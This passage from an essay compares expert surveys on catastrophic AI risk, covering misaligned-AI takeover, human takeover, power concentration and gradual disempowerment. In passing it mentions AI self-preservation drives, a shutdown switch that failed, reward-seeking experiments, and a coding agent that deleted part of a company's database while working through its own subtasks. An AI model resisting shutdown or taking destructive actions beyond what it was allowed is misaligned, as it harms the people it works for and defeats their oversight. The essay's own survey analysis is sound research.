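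Most respondents thought some scenarios were clearly likelier than others, even though these figures suggest a field that found them all about equally likely. About three-quarters gave at least one scenario 5% or less, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. On average, answers differed from the typical one by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario.

For comparison, if the respondents had split into six equal camps, each putting 100% on a different option, the average for each option would have been about 17%. One camp would have been 83 points above that average and the other five 17 points below it, making the average difference about 28 points. The actual average differences were between a third and two-thirds as large. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

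Misaligned AI was still the leading explanation. The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the superintelligence scenario and Christiano's two failures. But 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field, possibly because they now expected some other catastrophe first.

The survey's main weakness is its definition of a catastrophe due to AI, which covered any catastrophe humanity could have avoided by making different decisions about AI. Taken literally, that includes a nuclear war in which AI plays no part, if a well-designed AI would have prevented it. The scenarios could also overlap, and Clarke and his colleagues said they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again. The survey is now mostly of historical interest because it came out four years before the papers on gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups.

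### What people in the field want to work on

A more recent survey of similar people comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk. In February 2026, before the event, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with a range from 5% to 95%.

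The question did not mention AI, so the 25% covers all causes. One respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Some respondents also doubted that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe if the future still reflected human values.

The attendees agreed more about what deserves attention. Of the 59, 43 wanted more or much more work on human takeover, and the average answer was +0.78 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average for misaligned AI takeover was −0.14, a slight preference for less work. But those who thought AI would likely be able to do over 90% of today's jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected this later leaned clearly towards less.

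The organisers asked where the next resources should go, so the answers don't show that attendees think human takeover is more likely than AI takeover. One respondent explained that they had answered mainly according to which problems were most neglected. Respondents may also have understood the question differently from one another. Anyone who imagined a fixed budget had to take from one cause to give to another, while others could vote for more of everything.

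One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a set of ideas. The reading list also included memos by prominent members of the community in favour of work on human takeover. In the critic's view, the survey then presented the result as a consensus of leaders, although the group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. Another critic named five schools of thought outside the group's mainstream, including MIRI's and Anthropic's. An attendee estimated that about half of the five had decent representation.

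The organiser replied that a meeting about existential risk attracts people who worry about it, that attendees had voted the memos up, and that many had probably answered before reading them. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the memos produced the result, but it does not do much to address the concern about who was invited, because people who already agreed would have given the same answers without any memos. The survey is good evidence that human takeover has become a priority within one influential circle, though it is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks.

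### Four risks over five years

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a much wider group of 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

Each expert rated only those of the 24 risks in which they claimed some expertise. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that both take practical, cost-effective precautions. Four of the risks relate most directly to the framings.

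| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, current practices | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

The order in the third column means little, because the 95% confidence interval for power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%) includes the estimates for the other three. Precautions cut the estimated risk from competitive dynamics by more than half, but the risk from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. One expert's explanation was that the companies developing AI are often the ones best placed to profit from it, so technical fixes do little to spread the power. But Saeri and colleagues described the precautions only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

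The categories fit the framings only loosely. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from criminals, misaligned systems and accidents, so a high figure for it supports several framings. "Power centralisation" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as the sort of regime Davidson fears. "Competitive dynamics" covers races between companies as well as states, and the harm it describes is the release of unsafe systems, not war.

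"Catastrophic" also has a much broader meaning here than in most of the existential risk literature. A risk qualified if it could kill more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or do comparable damage to things like privacy or democracy. The financial threshold is a tenth of the one in Carlsmith's damage premise, and Hurricane Katrina would have exceeded it. Humanity could recover from most events of that size.

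Estimates are much lower under a stricter definition. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Even the lowest figure in the table is twenty times the top of that range. Part of the gap is probably due to who gave the estimates, since specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do.

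The five-year horizon disadvantages framings that focus on slow change. A cyberattack or a reckless release could easily happen by 2030, but a thirty-year decline in human influence would barely show by then. Saeri and colleagues chose five years because experts could still reason from visible trends over that period. This choice makes the answers more useful to a regulator but less useful to someone who wants to know which danger is most likely to be permanent.

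Letting experts choose their subjects may also have raised the estimates, because people seldom specialise in a risk they don't believe is real. One question avoided this problem because everybody chose up to three of the 24 risks as their top concerns. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of the panel), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

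### What worries AI researchers at large

People who specialise in AI risk are a small minority of those who work on AI. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London emailed almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers, for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They received 4,260 usable responses, in the largest such survey they know of. The survey asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

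Of the 3,718 respondents, 3.4% mentioned existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control, 3.9% the concentration of power, 1.0% disempowerment and 0.2% geopolitics. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The answers suggest that researchers think about everyday harms far more than extinction. But the question asked for only one worry, so the answers don't show how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. Someone who named an everyday harm may also believe that AI could cause a catastrophe.

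The team deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. They argue that such questions treat researchers as if they had special access to the future, and that the resulting numbers obscure how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. That is a fair criticism of some forecasting surveys, but the open question leaves out respondents' second and third worries.

The percentages also depend on how the team sorted the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges that she read thousands of them by hand and that subjective judgement shaped the categories. She adds that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI. The two categories together make up at most 7.4%, since one answer could count in both. It is just as unclear how to classify answers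 about jobs. Someone who wrote about mass unemployment may have feared a bad decade for office workers or the permanent loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The response rate was only 7.6%, and the survey was available only in English. One comparison within the sample is still useful because it does not require the sample to be typical. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think so. The sceptics were much more likely to worry about hype, at 10% against 2%.

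### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked experts what they think advanced AI will be like and how dangerous it is. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Two-thirds were academics, and only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study.

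The experts rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four of them show the main division.

| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
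| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Field found that experts who saw future AI as a tool also tended to think that they could switch it off and that others exaggerate the risks. Field calls this cluster of opinions "AI as controllable tool". The opposite cluster, "AI as uncontrollable agent", includes the expectation that AI will have drives for self-preservation and the view that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field identified the clusters from correlations between pairs of answers, and they do not divide the 111 experts neatly into two camps.

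The three professions gave fairly similar answers about self-preservation but disagreed far more about the off switch, where safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. There were too few safety researchers for the exact gap to be reliable, but the professions seem to disagree less about whether AI will acquire goals than about whether people could stop it if it did.

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. About 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of the experts who knew about it, 15% thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

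These links are modest. The strongest correlation Field reports between familiarity and the key beliefs is −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find the arguments silly have little reason to learn the vocabulary. Field also had participants read either a warning about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and their opinions hardly changed. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

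The 10% response rate is the survey's biggest weakness. People who care about AI safety may have been more likely to respond, but so may people who are tired of hearing about it, and nobody knows which effect was larger. Either bias could shift the percentages, and if people with strong views on both sides were overrepresented, the clusters would look more distinct than they are.

### Why the results cannot be pooled

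It is tempting to combine the surveys into one estimate of what experts believe, but they measured different things.

| Survey | Respondents | Date of answers | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | 75 safety and governance researchers | 2021 | Which scenario is to blame, if AI has caused a catastrophe |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 3,718 authors of AI papers | Mid-2024 | Their one greatest worry |
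| Field | 111 AI experts, mostly academics | By January 2025 | Agreement with nine statements |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 specialists in AI risk | Late 2025 | Chance that each risk causes a catastrophe by 2030 |
| Summit on Existential Security | 59 attendees | February 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, and where resources should go |

Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and attributes 80% of that risk to misaligned AI, while another puts the chance at 50% and attributes 20% of it to misaligned AI. In the 2021 survey, the first would look four times as worried about misalignment, but their overall probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is 1.6%, compared with 10% for the second.

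Similar groups of respondents can look calm or alarmed depending on what a survey asks. Field cites a large AI Impacts survey in which roughly 40% of AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. In the University College London survey, 3.4% named existential risk as their greatest worry. Both figures could be accurate, and campaigners on either side could quote only the one that supports their case.

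Even estimates from a single survey may not be safe to add together. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the Delphi estimates into one total, because the categories overlap and one risk can set off another. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so adding those 18 figures would give at least 180%.

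The answers are also becoming outdated. The most recent are from February 2026, before the experiments on reward seeking in o3, the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's two pauses. Experts who thought in 2024 that people could always turn AI off might change their answer after reading about a kill switch that failed, or they might keep it because people did stop the model in the end.

### Does a view of AI's agency decide the framing?

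None of the five surveys asked the same people both how far they expect AI to act as an agent and which catastrophe they consider most likely. The evidence that these views are linked is therefore indirect, though some of the Delphi experts explained their reasoning in writing.

One of them argued that harm arises because of human values in the model, "not because AI has its own goals". Another replied with the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while working through its own list of subtasks. The second expert was willing to call this pursuing a goal, even if the goal arises very differently from a person's, and noted that the same mistake with aviation records could cause mayhem. A third expected many narrow systems, each pursuing a limited aim such as profit or user engagement, and so predicted many moderate harms. That expert thought a single superintelligence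 would lead to more extreme outcomes, either safe or catastrophic. These experts were rating the same risk but imagined different disasters because they had different ideas of what an AI agent is.

Field also found that people who regard AI as a tool tend to worry less about catastrophe. Still, 37% think that future AIs will be tools without goals and 77% think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 14% think both, assuming that the same people rated both statements. These views are consistent, because a tool without goals can still help a dictator or make workers unnecessary. One of Field's respondents thought the most pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another complained that people attribute catastrophic risk to rogue AI and overlook slow damage to society.

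Denying that AI will have goals of its own therefore rules out a contest with machines and most versions of active loss of control, but human takeover, rivalry between states and gradual disempowerment remain possible. Accepting that AI will have such goals does much less to settle which risk is the main one. The safety and governance researchers surveyed in 2021 divided the risk among all the scenarios they were offered. At the 2026 summit, presumably few people doubted that misaligned AI is possible, yet most attendees wanted more work on the risk from rulers with obedient AI. Their views on whether misalignment needed more work depended partly on how soon they expected AI to be able to do most jobs.
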